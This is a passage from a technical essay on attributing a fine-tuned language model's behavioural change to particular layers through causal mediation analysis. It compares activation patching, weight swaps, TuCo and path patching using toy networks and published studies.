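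If the boundary covers the whole residual stream at every token position, there is no confounder that the treatment itself changes, like the students' fear. The early layers can then affect the outcome only through the residual stream at that boundary, provided the analyst also discards the attention cache.

Consistency also holds, because the late layers compute the same output from a given vector whether the model's own early layers produced it or the analyst copied it in. If the outcome is a sampled answer rather than a logit difference, the random draws are another background variable, and the analyst should either fix them or score a fixed answer.

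The split doesn't need the cross-world assumption, because a hybrid run measures Y(U_B, L_D) directly. A property of the prompt may, like the knee gene, alter the early state only in the base model and the late layers' output only in the tuned one. The hybrid run already includes the effect of any such property, so we don't have to assume there is none.

Researchers who study people sometimes replace the cross-world assumption with the assumption that the treatment has the same effect at every value of the mediator. Imai and colleagues quote a description of that alternative as "very restrictive and unrealistic". One can test this assumption in a network because it implies an interaction of zero. It fails for the released model pairs Zhou measured, whose average interaction was well above zero.

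Positivity is the only condition that fails outright. On a given prompt, the tuned early layers always produce U_D, so the tuned late layers never receive U_B in normal use. In the newscast study, such a gap would leave the researchers with no students to average. A network produces an output for any vector, so the analyst can still compute the missing cell. But nobody trained the tuned late layers on states like U_B, so their output may reflect how they handle unfamiliar input more than what the new weights do in the tuned model. In that case, the hybrid run's result is correct but of doubtful interest. Determining whether this has happened requires empirical tests of the hybrid states.

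Later layers can also compensate for a replacement. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. This violates no causal assumption, because every layer's function stays the same and only its input changes. But the effect of replacing a layer can therefore be much smaller than what the layer normally adds to the answer.

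### When an earlier layer feeds both routes

The boundary between two layers is an unusually convenient mediator because earlier layers can affect the readout only through it. A single middle layer is harder to use as a mediator because fine-tuning has usually changed the layers before it too, and their outputs reach the readout both through that layer and through the residual stream around it.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) studied this structure in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, using the AIDS drug AZT as their example. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers. Suppose we ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without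 AZT, and everything else responded normally. We must then use the value pneumonia has with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and the value it has without AZT for its effect on antibiotics.

They call a variable in this position a recanting witness, after a witness who changes his story. R is a recanting witness for a chosen set of paths from Z to Y if the set includes a path from Z through R to Y, and another path from R to Y lies outside the set. If such a variable exists, no collection of ordinary experiments can identify the effect along the chosen paths. If none exists, and no two variables share an unobserved cause, experiments can identify it. The same question about painkillers is answerable because headaches have no second path to survival.

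To prove the negative result, Avin and colleagues construct two imaginary populations, each with three equally likely types of person. R is 0 or 1:

| Type | First population, untreated | First population, treated | Second population, untreated | Second population, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both populations, R is 1 for two thirds of people without treatment and for one third with it. The treatment changes R for everyone in the first population but for only a third of people in the second. No trial can detect this difference, because no one can be observed both with and without treatment. Suppose R acts along one path with its untreated value and along the other with its treated value, and the outcome is 1 if either value is 1 or a fair coin lands heads. The outcome is then 1 for everyone in the first population, but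 0 for one person in six in the second.

With a language model, the researcher can run each prompt through both checkpoints and record both values, so she can compute the effect along a path. But she still has to choose which value the earlier layers supply along each path, because the recorded values don't determine that choice.

Suppose a three-layer network has a residual stream that starts at 0. Fine-tuning changed only layer 1, which adds 0 in the base model and 2 in the tuned model. Layer 2 adds a copy of its input, and layer 3 adds max(h − 3, 0), where h is its input. The mediator is the output of layer 2.

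| Layer 1's value on the route around layer 2 | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0 (base) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (base) | 2 (tuned) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (tuned) | 0 (base) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (tuned) | 2 (tuned) | 1 | 5 |

The effect through layer 2 is 2 if the route around layer 2 keeps the base value and 3 if that route has the tuned value. In the two middle rows, layer 1 has a different value on each of its two routes.

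Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe that the residual stream creates such a bypass around every component of a transformer. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 medium by their effect on the name-choosing task, once with the bypass at its original value and once at its altered value, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. On a grammar task in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differed by a single word, the correlation was 0.996.

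They also prove a bound that explains the contrast:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C

Here δ_M is the change in the mediator, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and C is the maximum curvature of the remaining computation over the region between the four runs. Their two runs differ in the prompt, but the bound also holds for a fine-tune if the layers after the mediator have the same weights in all four runs. If a fine-tune barely changes the early layers, the disagreement is therefore small unless the later computation is sharply curved.

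Online businesses run into the same structure. In *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, Yin and Hong (2019) studied how a new recommendation module on the marketplace Etsy affected purchases by changing how often people clicked on search results. Etsy has hundreds of pages and modules, and what users did on the unmeasured ones could influence both their search clicks and their purchases. So they redefined the effects to specify which value that other behavior takes on each route. In one version of their indirect effect, search clicks change as they would under the new module, including any change caused by behavior further upstream. On other routes to purchases, the upstream behavior has the effect it would have under the old module.

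Yin and Hong made the choice explicit and could then estimate the effect with two linear regressions, but only by assuming that all the relationships were linear, including those among variables they had not measured. An analyst of a network doesn't need to assume linearity but should still make the choice explicit. "The effect through layer 20" is incomplete without specifying which model supplies the stream around layer 20.

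### Weight changes as separate parts of the treatment

Some critics reject natural effects because no intervention on a patient corresponds to Y(a, M(a′)). The interventionist approach of James Robins, Thomas Richardson and Ilya Shpitser avoids this objection by splitting the treatment into components instead of intervening on the mediator. The standard example is smoking. Suppose nicotine contributes to heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in smoke contribute only in other ways. Researchers could then use nicotine-free cigarettes in an actual trial to measure the effect of smoking that doesn't go through blood pressure.

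Andrews and Didelez describe the general form, in which the treatment A has two components: A^M, which affects the outcome only through the mediator, and A^Y, which affects it only by other routes. In ordinary data the two always have the same value, but if they can be set separately, Y(A^Y = a, A^M = a′) replaces Y(a, M(a′)). Effects defined this way are called separable. An experiment can in principle refute the assumptions behind them, for instance by showing that nicotine damages the heart directly.

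A drug's two components are usually hypothetical, but a fine-tune's are already separate because a checkpoint stores each layer's weights as distinct arrays. In the 32-layer model cut after layer 19, A^M is the change to the first 19 layers and A^Y is the change to the last 13. A checkpoint with tuned weights in the first 19 layers and base weights in the last 13 can be run like any other model, and on a fixed sequence of tokens its outcome is exactly Y(U_D, L_B). The cross-world and separable formulas give the same number because copying the whole state across the boundary is equivalent to swapping all the weights before it.

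The separation fails when a model uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to compute the logits, as GPT-2 and some other models do, because a change to that matrix belongs to both components unless the analyst stores two copies. It also fails during generation, because the late weights influence the first token of the answer. That token becomes input to the early layers, so A^Y affects the mediator. Scoring a fixed answer removes this loop.

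The argument also applies to swapping a single layer's weights. A base model with only layer 20 replaced by its tuned version is an ordinary network in a single world, so we can define its output without a nested counterfactual. The same is true of all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations of base and tuned layers in a 32-layer model.

Patching the output of layer 20 instead combines a vector that depends on tuned weights in layers 1 to 19 with a surrounding stream that depends on base weights in those same layers. No single setting of the weights produces both. In the three-layer network, only layer 1 changed, so there are just two possible models, with outcomes 0 and 5. The outcomes of 2 occur only under patching. Getting a 2 from an ordinary run would require a larger network with two copies of layer 1, one feeding layer 2 and one feeding the stream around it. Patching and swapping weights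 agree for the first layer that fine-tuning changed, since its input is the same in both models. For any later layer, a single-activation patch depends on the cross-world construction, unlike a weight swap.

None of this makes the patch wrong, because we can compute cross-world quantities in a network. But the separable reading has a practical advantage because its result predicts the behavior of a model that an engineer could deploy.

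Even when the parts can be set separately, the resulting effects may not be informative. Consider a base model whose early half writes +1 to the stream and whose late half outputs the number it receives. A hypothetical tuned model writes −1 instead, and its late half reverses the sign. Both models output 1, so the total effect is zero, but combining either model's early half with the other's late half gives −1. The split then gives a pure direct effect of −2, a pure indirect effect of −2 and an interaction of +4. These numbers are correct, but they reflect a change in internal notation that leaves the behavior untouched. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a wholesale change of notation is unlikely, but smaller shifts of this kind could contribute to any measured interaction.

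### What averaging over prompts adds

For one prompt and one fixed outcome, the four runs involve no statistical inference. Most published results are averages over many prompts, which requires assuming that the prompts represent the cases of interest. In McGrath and colleagues' terms, the prompts stand for the distribution of the background variable, the only part of the causal model that the weights don't determine.

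The most common mistake is selecting examples by their outcome. If engineers keep only prompts that the tuned model answered in JSON, the average total effect will be larger than it is for users' requests in general. Zhou's procedure selects in a similar way because it compares the models where their top choices first differ. Those positions are a sensible place to look for an explanation of the difference, but averages over them don't describe typical tokens. Prompts written from one template are another problem, because a thousand of them may vary only in a name or a number. A narrow confidence interval then shows that the result is stable for that template, but not whether it would hold for a differently worded request.

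The hybrid runs must also pair each prompt with its own states. Some researchers use a state drawn from other prompts, which gives an interventional effect, which is defined differently. Andrews and Didelez note that interventional direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Using an average state over many prompts causes a further problem, because the outcome of one run on an average state generally differs from the average outcome of many runs. It is safer to compute all the terms for each prompt and then average them.

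## Separate a layer's own weight change from the changed input it receives

Splitting the model at one boundary lets us attribute the change only to whole groups of layers. To measure a single layer's contribution, we can run the same four combinations on that layer alone, pairing its base or tuned weights with the residual stream from either model.

With the layer index left out, f^B and f^T are the layer's two versions, and h^B and h^T are the streams that reach it. Start from the change in the layer's output, then add and subtract f^B(h^T), the base layer's output on the tuned input:

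f^T(h^T) − f^B(h^B) = [f^T(h^T) − f^B(h^T)] + [f^B(h^T) − f^B(h^B)]

The second bracket is the inherited effect, since the weights stay the same and only the input changes. The first bracket is what the new weights do at the tuned input. They may do something else at the base input, so we split the bracket once more:

own-weight effect = f^T(h^B) − f^B(h^B)

inherited effect = f^B(h^T) − f^B(h^B)

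interaction = f^T(h^T) − f^B(h^T) − f^T(h^B) + f^B(h^B)

In the two-layer network from earlier, layer 2 adds k·max(h − 1, 0). Fine-tuning raises k from 1 to 2, and the altered layer 1 raises layer 2's input from 0 to 3. Layer 2 therefore adds 0 in the base model and 4 in the tuned one. Its own-weight effect is 0, because neither version adds anything at an input of 0. Its inherited effect is 2, which is what the old layer adds at an input of 3. The remaining 2 of the total change is the interaction.

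In a real model each term is a vector. The vectors sum to the total change, but their lengths generally don't sum to its length. If the new weights move the layer's output 3 units in some direction and the changed input moves it 3 units back, the layer's output is the same in both models even though both effects are large.

Inherited effects are hard to avoid in a transformer because attention and the MLP usually normalize their input, rescaling it to a standard length. If an early layer starts adding a large vector that a later layer doesn't use, rescaling shrinks the rest of that later layer's input, so its output still changes.

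The split also depends on what we count as one component. If only a layer's attention weights changed, the resulting change in its MLP's output is part of the layer's own-weight effect when we treat the whole layer as one component, but it is an inherited effect when we treat the MLP separately.

### Averaging the two orders

A customer's credit score can rise because she became wealthier or because the bank replaced its scoring model. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, divide such a change between the input and the mechanism, their word for the function that turns the input into the output. As with installing layers one at a time, the shares depend on the order. They remove this dependence with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a participant's contribution over all orders. With only two participants there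 are two orders, so for a layer the shares are

weights: ½[f^T(h^B) − f^B(h^B)] + ½[f^T(h^T) − f^B(h^T)]

input: ½[f^B(h^T) − f^B(h^B)] + ½[f^T(h^T) − f^T(h^B)]

Each share equals the corresponding effect plus half the interaction. In the two-layer network, the share is 0 + 1 = 1 for layer 2's weights and 2 + 1 = 3 for its input.

For a linear mechanism, the weights' contribution is the change in the multiplier times the average input, and the input's contribution is the change in the input times the average multiplier. In the linear toy model, the multiplier rose from 3 to 4 and the input from 2 to 3, so layer 2's output rose from 6 to 12. The weights contribute 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 of that increase, and the input contributes 3.5 × 1 = 3.5.

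Budhathoki and colleagues prove that their method satisfies two axioms. Under the dummy axiom, a cause that did not change gets a share of zero, and under completeness the shares add up to the total change. Both are reasonable, but each of the two orders satisfies them on its own, so they don't justify averaging over using either order alone. We average because nothing in the problem favors one order over the other.

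The average also discards information that an engineer may need. Layer 2 would get the same shares of 1 and 3 if it had an own-weight effect of 1, an inherited effect of 3 and no interaction. Copying the new layer into the base model would then raise the output by 1, whereas in the two-layer network it does nothing. New weights can also get a share of zero even though the layer's function has changed, for example if they add 1 at the base input and subtract 1 at the tuned input. An engineer can compute the averages from the three terms but can't recover the terms from the averages. The Shapley value also becomes harder to compute with many layers, because there are many more orders to average over.

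### Three ways to measure the same layer

Researchers usually measure one quantity per layer instead of all three terms, and common methods such as activation patching and weight swaps measure different quantities. In a third method, from *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) run the tuned model and compare what each layer adds to the stream with what the base version of that layer would have added to the same stream. They call the difference the fine-tuning component.

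| Measurement | Difference in the layer's output | Terms included | Layer 2 of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the tuned output into the base run | f^T(h^T) − f^B(h^B) | own + inherited + interaction | 4 |
| Swap the tuned weights into the base model | f^T(h^B) − f^B(h^B) | own | 0 |
| Fine-tuning component | f^T(h^T) − f^B(h^T) | own + interaction | 2 |

The fine-tuning component is also what the layer's output loses if an engineer puts the old layer back into the tuned model.

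Suppose fine-tuning had not changed layer 2, so k stayed at 1. The effect of the weight swap and the fine-tuning component would both be zero. Patching layer 2's output would still raise the base model's outcome by 2, because the layer adds 2 in the tuned run and 0 in the base run. Activation patching therefore violates the dummy axiom if one reads its result as a measure of the layer's weights.

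### What a patched output contains

Cross-model patching began with a study of entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences that placed objects in seven labeled boxes, then asked what one box contained. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic rather than on this task, scored 82%.

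Prakash and colleagues first traced the task to 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. One group of heads finds the position of the right object in the text, another carries that position to the end of the prompt, and a third, the "value fetchers", copies the object at that position into the answer. Used alone in the two arithmetic models, the same 72 heads achieved 88% to 89% of the models' full accuracy. The circuits they found directly in those models were larger, with 175 heads, and included most of the original 72.

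They then ran Llama-7B and a tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of one group of heads from the tuned run into Llama's. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama to the tuned model's accuracy. Copying the outputs of the heads that carry the position also improved Llama's accuracy substantially.

The value fetchers' output in the tuned run depends on the position they receive, so better output doesn't show that arithmetic training improved the value fetchers themselves. An unchanged value fetcher that received a clearer position would also have copied the right object more often. The second patch is evidence that this happens, because it raises accuracy by improving the information available to the value fetchers and other later components while leaving the value fetchers' base weights in place. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the extra heads and better encoding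 by the shared heads contributed. To measure how much of the gain comes from the value fetchers' own weights, one would have to install their tuned weights in Llama-7B, where they would receive Llama's own position signal.

### What exact weight swaps find

Sun and colleagues' Weight Patching method makes that kind of swap. They also patched activations between the same two models on the same prompts, so the difference between the two results comes from the intervention, not the task.

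Their outcome measure, which they call an anchor, is an internal state instead of a token. They ran the tuned model on prompts with an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters, and on the same prompts without it. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the residual streams at one token position to get a direction v. They then added each layer's direction to the base model's stream and chose the layer where this best restored the behavior. By default this was layer 17 of 28 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, layer 20 of 32 in the 8-billion one and layer 27 of 40 in the 13-billion one. The measure F is the similarity between a model's state at that layer and v.

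The exact score of a component c is the part of the gap between the two models that its tuned weights close:

E_w(c) = average over prompts of [F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

The activation score E_a(c) has the same form, except that the base model keeps its weights and receives c's activation from the tuned run. A score of 1 means that changing c alone closes the whole gap.

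The later layers are base layers in both cases, so for an MLP neuron, E_w reflects f^T(h^B), the tuned neuron's output on the base input, and E_a reflects f^T(h^T), its output on the tuned input. If a neuron has a high activation score and a low weight score, most of its apparent importance must come from its changed input, either through the inherited effect or through the interaction. Separating the inherited effect from the interaction would require one more hybrid run, in which the base neuron processes the tuned input and the base model receives the result.

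On the capital-letters task, Sun and colleagues found middle-layer heads by patching activations and shallow neurons by swapping weights. Some evidence suggests that the heads get their signal from those neurons. Sun and colleagues used a gradient estimate to trace which neurons supplied the 20 heads with the highest activation scores. The overlap between these neurons and the ones found by swapping weights was about one half on this task and about one third over six tasks.

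They also copied the tuned weights of the top-ranked 5% of heads and neurons into the base model. Components chosen by weight score restored more of the instruction following than components chosen by activation score. This is expected, since the test is itself a weight swap, but it extends the result from the internal direction v to the model's answers.

Two features of the method may exaggerate the contrast. First, Sun and colleagues swap only a head's query and output weights, because in many models several heads share key and value weights. In the 3-billion-parameter model, 24 heads share 8 sets. If training improved what a head reads by changing its key or value weights, the improvement counts toward E_a but not toward any head's E_w. Second, components after the anchor layer cannot affect the anchor, so the search for sources covers only the layers before it. For later components, Sun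 and colleagues instead compared the models' next-token probabilities and found that neurons there play a large part in turning the internal state into text.

Swapping components one at a time can also miss a group that works only together, because each swap measures an own-weight effect with every other component at its base weights. Sun and colleagues saw signs of such groups. Disabling a fairly small set of shallow neurons made the behavior collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it. Testing larger groups exactly takes a lot of compute. Even exact single-swap scores for all neurons took about 25 hours in the smallest model and 20 days in the largest on three consumer graphics cards, so the initial screening usually relies on a first-order gradient estimate.

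### Replacing the whole stream

Some studies patch the residual stream itself, not a layer's addition to it. A patch after layer 8 then transfers the effects of everything that fine-tuning changed in the layers up to and including layer 8. Software libraries often label this vector the layer's "hidden state", which makes it easy to mistake for something the layer produced on its own.

In the two-layer network, copying the tuned stream into the base run after layer 1 raises the outcome by 5. Copying it after layer 2 raises the outcome by 7, which is the total effect.

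Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, applied such a patch to Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The test set had 80 prompts, each with one response that human raters had preferred and one they had rejected. The outcome was the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Replacing the base model's hidden states one layer at a time had the largest effect near layer 8 of 16 and little effect in early and late layers. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning is localized in the middle of the network.

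Whether this follows depends partly on which token positions the patch replaced, which the paper doesn't specify. If it replaced every position, a patch after the last layer gives the base model's readout the tuned model's exact final state, so the outcome must equal the tuned model's, apart from the effect of any changes fine-tuning made to the readout. A small effect there would mean that the two models hardly differ on these prompts, so there would be little behavioral change to localize.

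Now suppose the patch replaced only the prompt positions. It could then affect the response tokens only through later layers' attention to those positions. No layers follow the last one, so the effect there must be zero. The effect is also likely to be small in the first layers, because the two models' states have had little chance to diverge. The effect would therefore peak in the middle even if training had changed all 16 layers equally. Something similar happens if the patch covers only the last response token, since most of the log-probability comes from earlier positions.

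The reverse patch, from the base model into the tuned one, had minimal effect, which Chaudhury takes as a sign that alignment information flows in one direction. The split allows a more specific reading if the patch covered every position. The forward patch then measures the pure indirect effect of the layers up to the boundary, and the reverse patch measures their total indirect effect with its sign flipped. The first is large and the second is near zero, so the interaction must be negative and about as large as the pure indirect effect. The tuned upstream state would therefore matter when the late layers are untuned but have little effect when they are tuned. That would be redundancy between the two halves, and evidence against locating the change in one place.

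Chaudhury also tried to predict the effect of patching from how far each layer's state had moved, using LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, and Chaudhury treats this as independent support. But the coefficient is −0.18, so the effect tended to be smaller where that layer's state had moved further. The states of neighboring layers are also closely correlated, and LASSO tends to keep only one of several closely correlated predictors, so this result is weak evidence that the other layers don't matter.

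Whole-stream patches are more useful when we compare neighboring ones. If we patch just before layer l, the base version of the layer processes the tuned stream. If we patch just after it, the stream already contains what the tuned version added. Everything upstream and all later layers are the same in both runs, so the difference between them is the effect of replacing f^B(h^T) with f^T(h^T). In the two-layer network, this gives 7 − 5 = 2 for layer 2, which matches its fine-tuning component.

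### TuCo: the new weights at the tuned input

Nuti and colleagues compute the fine-tuning component for every layer in one pass through the tuned model. Starting from the embedded prompt, the algorithm computes three things at each layer l:

PTC_l = f_l^B(h(l))

FTC_l = f_l^T(h(l)) − PTC_l

h(l+1) = h(l) + PTC_l + FTC_l

PTC stands for the pre-training component and FTC for the fine-tuning component. Their sum is the tuned layer's real output, so the stream h is exactly the tuned model's. The algorithm adds up each component over all layers at the last token and compares the two sums:

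TuCo = ‖ΣFTC_l‖₁ / (‖ΣPTC_l‖₁ + ‖ΣFTC_l‖₁)

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as two ordinary forward passes.

Nuti and colleagues suggest reading TuCo as the fraction of the final state attributable to the fine-tuning component. This is a fair reading, but that fraction can differ from the fraction that fine-tuning caused. In the two-layer network, the fine-tuning components are 3 and 2, and the pre-training components are 0 and 2, so TuCo is 5/7, or 71%. But fine-tuning caused all of the final 7, because the base model's outcome is 0. The 2 outside the fine-tuning components is layer 2's inherited effect. TuCo counts it as pre-training because the old weights produce it, though only in response to a new input.

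The inherited effects reappear in the theorem that motivates the measure. Let β be the largest value that the same ratio reaches at any depth, using the sums up to that depth and all token positions. Nuti and colleagues prove that

‖h^T(L) − h^B(L)‖₁ ≤ L · M · (1 + B)^L · β/(1 − β)

L is the number of layers, M is the largest output a base layer can produce, and B limits how much a base layer's output can change per unit change in its input. The proof first shows that the gap between the two models' streams at any depth is at most the accumulated fine-tuning component plus B times the sum of gaps at all earlier depths. Grönwall's inequality turns this into a growth factor of (1 + B)^L. The definition of β then limits the fine-tuning component to β/(1 − β) times the accumulated pre-training component, which cannot exceed L · M.

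The growth factor accounts for base layers that amplify a change they inherit, but it makes the bound very loose. With 32 layers and B equal to 1, the factor is about 4.3 billion. If the accumulated pre-training component is zero while the fine-tuning component is not, as happens after layer 1 of the two-layer network, β is 1 and the bound is infinite. The theorem still shows that the final states must agree if β is zero and must be close if β is small enough.

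The same guarantee doesn't hold for TuCo, which uses the sums at the last layer instead of the largest ratio at any layer. Nuti and colleagues made this change so that the shares of pre-training and fine-tuning add up to one. But if an early layer's new weights add a vector and a later layer's new weights subtract it, the two cancel in the sum. TuCo can then be zero even though the vector altered the base computation in between and so changed the answer.

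Conversely, TuCo can be well above zero when the base and tuned models produce the same result. In an example adapted from one of theirs, the base model's first layer adds 1 to a stream that starts at 0, and its second layer adds a copy of its input, for a final value of 2. In the tuned model, the first layer adds 2 and the second adds nothing, so the final value is again 2. The pre-training components are 1 and 2 and the fine-tuning components are 1 and −2, so TuCo is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. A high TuCo therefore indicates that the new weights were active on a prompt, but finding out whether they changed the answer requires comparing the outputs.

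To test whether the component has anything to do with behavior, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α in every layer:

h(l+1) = h(l) + PTC_l + α · FTC_l

This gives the base model at α = 0 and the tuned model at α = 1. They tried seven values of α from 0.75 to 1.25 on 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personality, politics and morals. They chose the best value on some of the questions and measured its effect on the rest. Depending on the model, choosing α to increase agreement with a trait raised agreement by 1.55% to 5.18% on average, and choosing α to reduce agreement lowered it by 2.80% to 25.24%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the best α produced a significant improvement in 71% of the subjects, with average gains of 1.03% to 2.69%.

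These experiments show that the combined component affects behavior and that its strength after training is not always the best for a given task. They cannot show which layers produce the effect, because α changes all of them at once. The scaling also alters the stream that each layer after the first receives, so that layer's inherited effect changes along with its own contribution.

As a second check, Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo on chats between a person and an assistant with TuCo on 97-token excerpts from 1,000 web pages. Fine-tuning mostly uses conversations, so the new weights should contribute more to the chats. The probability that a random chat had a higher TuCo than a random web excerpt (0.5 would mean no separation) was between 0.89 and 1.0 for eight of the nine models and 0.63 for the ninth, Zephyr Gemma. So for most models, how much the new weights add to the stream depends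 strongly on the input, and a layer's score on chat prompts may not hold for other text.

Running TuCo's algorithm in the other direction gives the own-weight effect that TuCo leaves out. This pass runs the base model and, at each layer, also computes what the tuned version would have added to the base stream. The difference between the two outputs is that layer's own-weight effect, without any upstream changes. Together, the two passes give all four combinations of weights and input for every layer, using about as much compute as four ordinary forward passes. Subtracting the own-weight effect from the fine-tuning component leaves the interaction, and subtracting the base layer's normal output from its output on the tuned stream leaves the inherited effect. All of these are changes in what a layer adds to the stream, and later layers may amplify them, cancel them or leave them unused before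 they reach the outcome.

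## Trace a layer's change along its direct and indirect routes

Installing one tuned layer in the base model measures the total effect of the layer's new weights on the outcome. Suppose the tuned layer 20 raises the brace's margin over "The" by 3 logits. The layer may have added a vector that the readout converts directly into a higher brace score. It may instead have added a signal that has no direct effect on the readout's scores but that a later layer turns into a brace. Or it may have added 5 logits to the margin, of which later layers cancelled 2. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish a component that acts through a later one from a component that acts directly while the later one boosts or cancels its signal. Path patching can distinguish them because it lets a change reach only the parts of the network that the analyst chooses.

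### How path patching works

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method to find out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". A second prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names. To measure how one attention head, the sender, affects a chosen receiver, they ran the model four times:

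1. Run the second prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the original prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Record the value that the receiver would take.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to that value, and let everything after it respond.

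They first chose the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the correct name's margin, and further tests showed that these heads copy names into the answer. Next they used the copying heads' queries, the vectors that determine where those heads attend, as the receiver and found four heads that steer the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name. Working backward, they arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the same procedure on GPT-2 medium and found a similar circuit, as reported in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*.

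Both studies froze only the attention heads and recomputed the MLPs, so a head's "direct" effect in these studies includes its effect through later MLPs. Measuring a direct route on which no later layer responds requires freezing the MLPs as well.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A network with two layers f₀ and f₁ computes

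G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output: through both layers, through f₁ only, through f₀ only, and through neither. They give each path its own copy of the input:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. Setting only x₃ to the second prompt changes what f₁ receives from f₀ and leaves the other three paths unchanged. Pearl calls the result a path-specific effect, computed here by running the network.

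### The same procedure with two checkpoints

When we compare two checkpoints, the prompt stays the same and the change comes from one layer's weights. First run the base model and save the residual stream at every layer. Then compute layer l's own-weight effect:

d = f_l^T(h^B(l)) − f_l^B(h^B(l))

Three further measurements show what becomes of this vector.

Adding d to the base model's final state and applying the readout gives the effect of the direct route. Later layers don't run again, so their outputs stay the same as in the base run.

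To measure the route through the base layers, we add d to the stream just after layer l and run the remaining base layers. The total change in the outcome is the effect of the weight swap, and subtracting the direct effect from it leaves the effect mediated by the downstream layers.

Running the tuned versions of the remaining layers on the stream with d, and again on the stream without it, gives two outcomes. The difference between them, minus the direct effect, is the effect through the tuned layers. Every measurement should use the same readout, or the direct effect will not be comparable.

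In the two-layer network, where layer 2 adds k·max(h − 1, 0), layer 1's new weights add 3 to a stream that was 0, so the direct route contributes 3. Along the indirect route, the base layer 2 adds 2 and the tuned layer 2 adds 4. Layer 1's total effect is therefore 5 with the base layer 2 and 7 with the tuned one. The difference of 2 is the interaction from the four-run table.

The run without d is easy to forget because it gives 0 in that network. In the linear toy model, it gives 10. There, layer 1's change adds 1, and tuning raises layer 2's multiplier from 3 to 4. With layer 2 tuned, the final value is 15 with layer 1's change and 10 without it, so layer 1's effect is 5, with 1 direct and 4 through layer 2. Comparing 15 with the base model's 8 would give 7 and credit layer 1 with 2 units that come from layer 2's new weights alone.

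In a language model, d has one vector per token position, and only the vector at the last position can take the direct route. The others can affect the next token only if later attention layers carry their information to the last position. A layer that changes how the model processes the prompt may therefore have no direct effect.

Measuring direct routes takes only about two forward passes to compute d for every layer, plus the readout. Letting the later layers respond takes longer because each layer needs its own run. For a 32-layer model, this adds about 16 full passes if the later layers are base layers and 32 if they are tuned, since every tuned run needs a matching run without d.

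These measurements start from the base model. Measuring what the tuned model would lose without the layer's fine-tuning component requires starting from the tuned model's run and removing that component from the stream.

### Restricting the change to one receiver

To test whether layer l acts through a particular later layer m, freeze the layers between them, so that d arrives at m unaltered. Then compute how much m's output changes:

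e = f_m^B(h^B(m) + d) − f_m^B(h^B(m))

Adding e but not d to the final state gives the effect of the single path from l through m to the readout. If we instead add e to the stream just after m and run the remaining layers, as in Wang and colleagues' fourth run, the result also includes those layers' responses to m. Replacing f_m^B with f_m^T in both places shows how the tuned receiver would respond to the same change.

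The effects of single paths may not sum to the total effect. In the three-layer network from earlier, tuning makes layer 1 add 2 to a stream of 0. Layer 2 adds a copy of its input, and layer 3 adds max(h − 3, 0).

| Path of layer 1's change | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|
| Straight to the readout | 2 |
| Through layer 2 | 2 |
| Through layer 3 | 0 |
| Through layer 2, then layer 3 | 0 |
| All paths at once | 5 |

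The four single paths sum to 4. The missing 1 comes from layer 3, which responds only when its input exceeds 3. Layer 1's change and layer 2's response each raise that input by 2, but together they raise it to 4. An analyst who tested one path at a time would conclude that layer 3 contributes nothing.

### The final normalization

Most transformers rescale the final state to a standard length before the readout, so each layer's contribution to the logits depends on the length of the whole state. Without this rescaling, the logits would be a plain sum of the layers' contributions. McGrath and colleagues hold the scale at its value in the unpatched run, which makes each direct effect a linear function of the layer's output.

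If the scale is free to change, a layer can alter the outcome by lengthening the state. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this. Let S be the state's scale before a change and S′ its scale afterwards. If no later layer responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · old logit + (S/S′) · direct effect at the old scale

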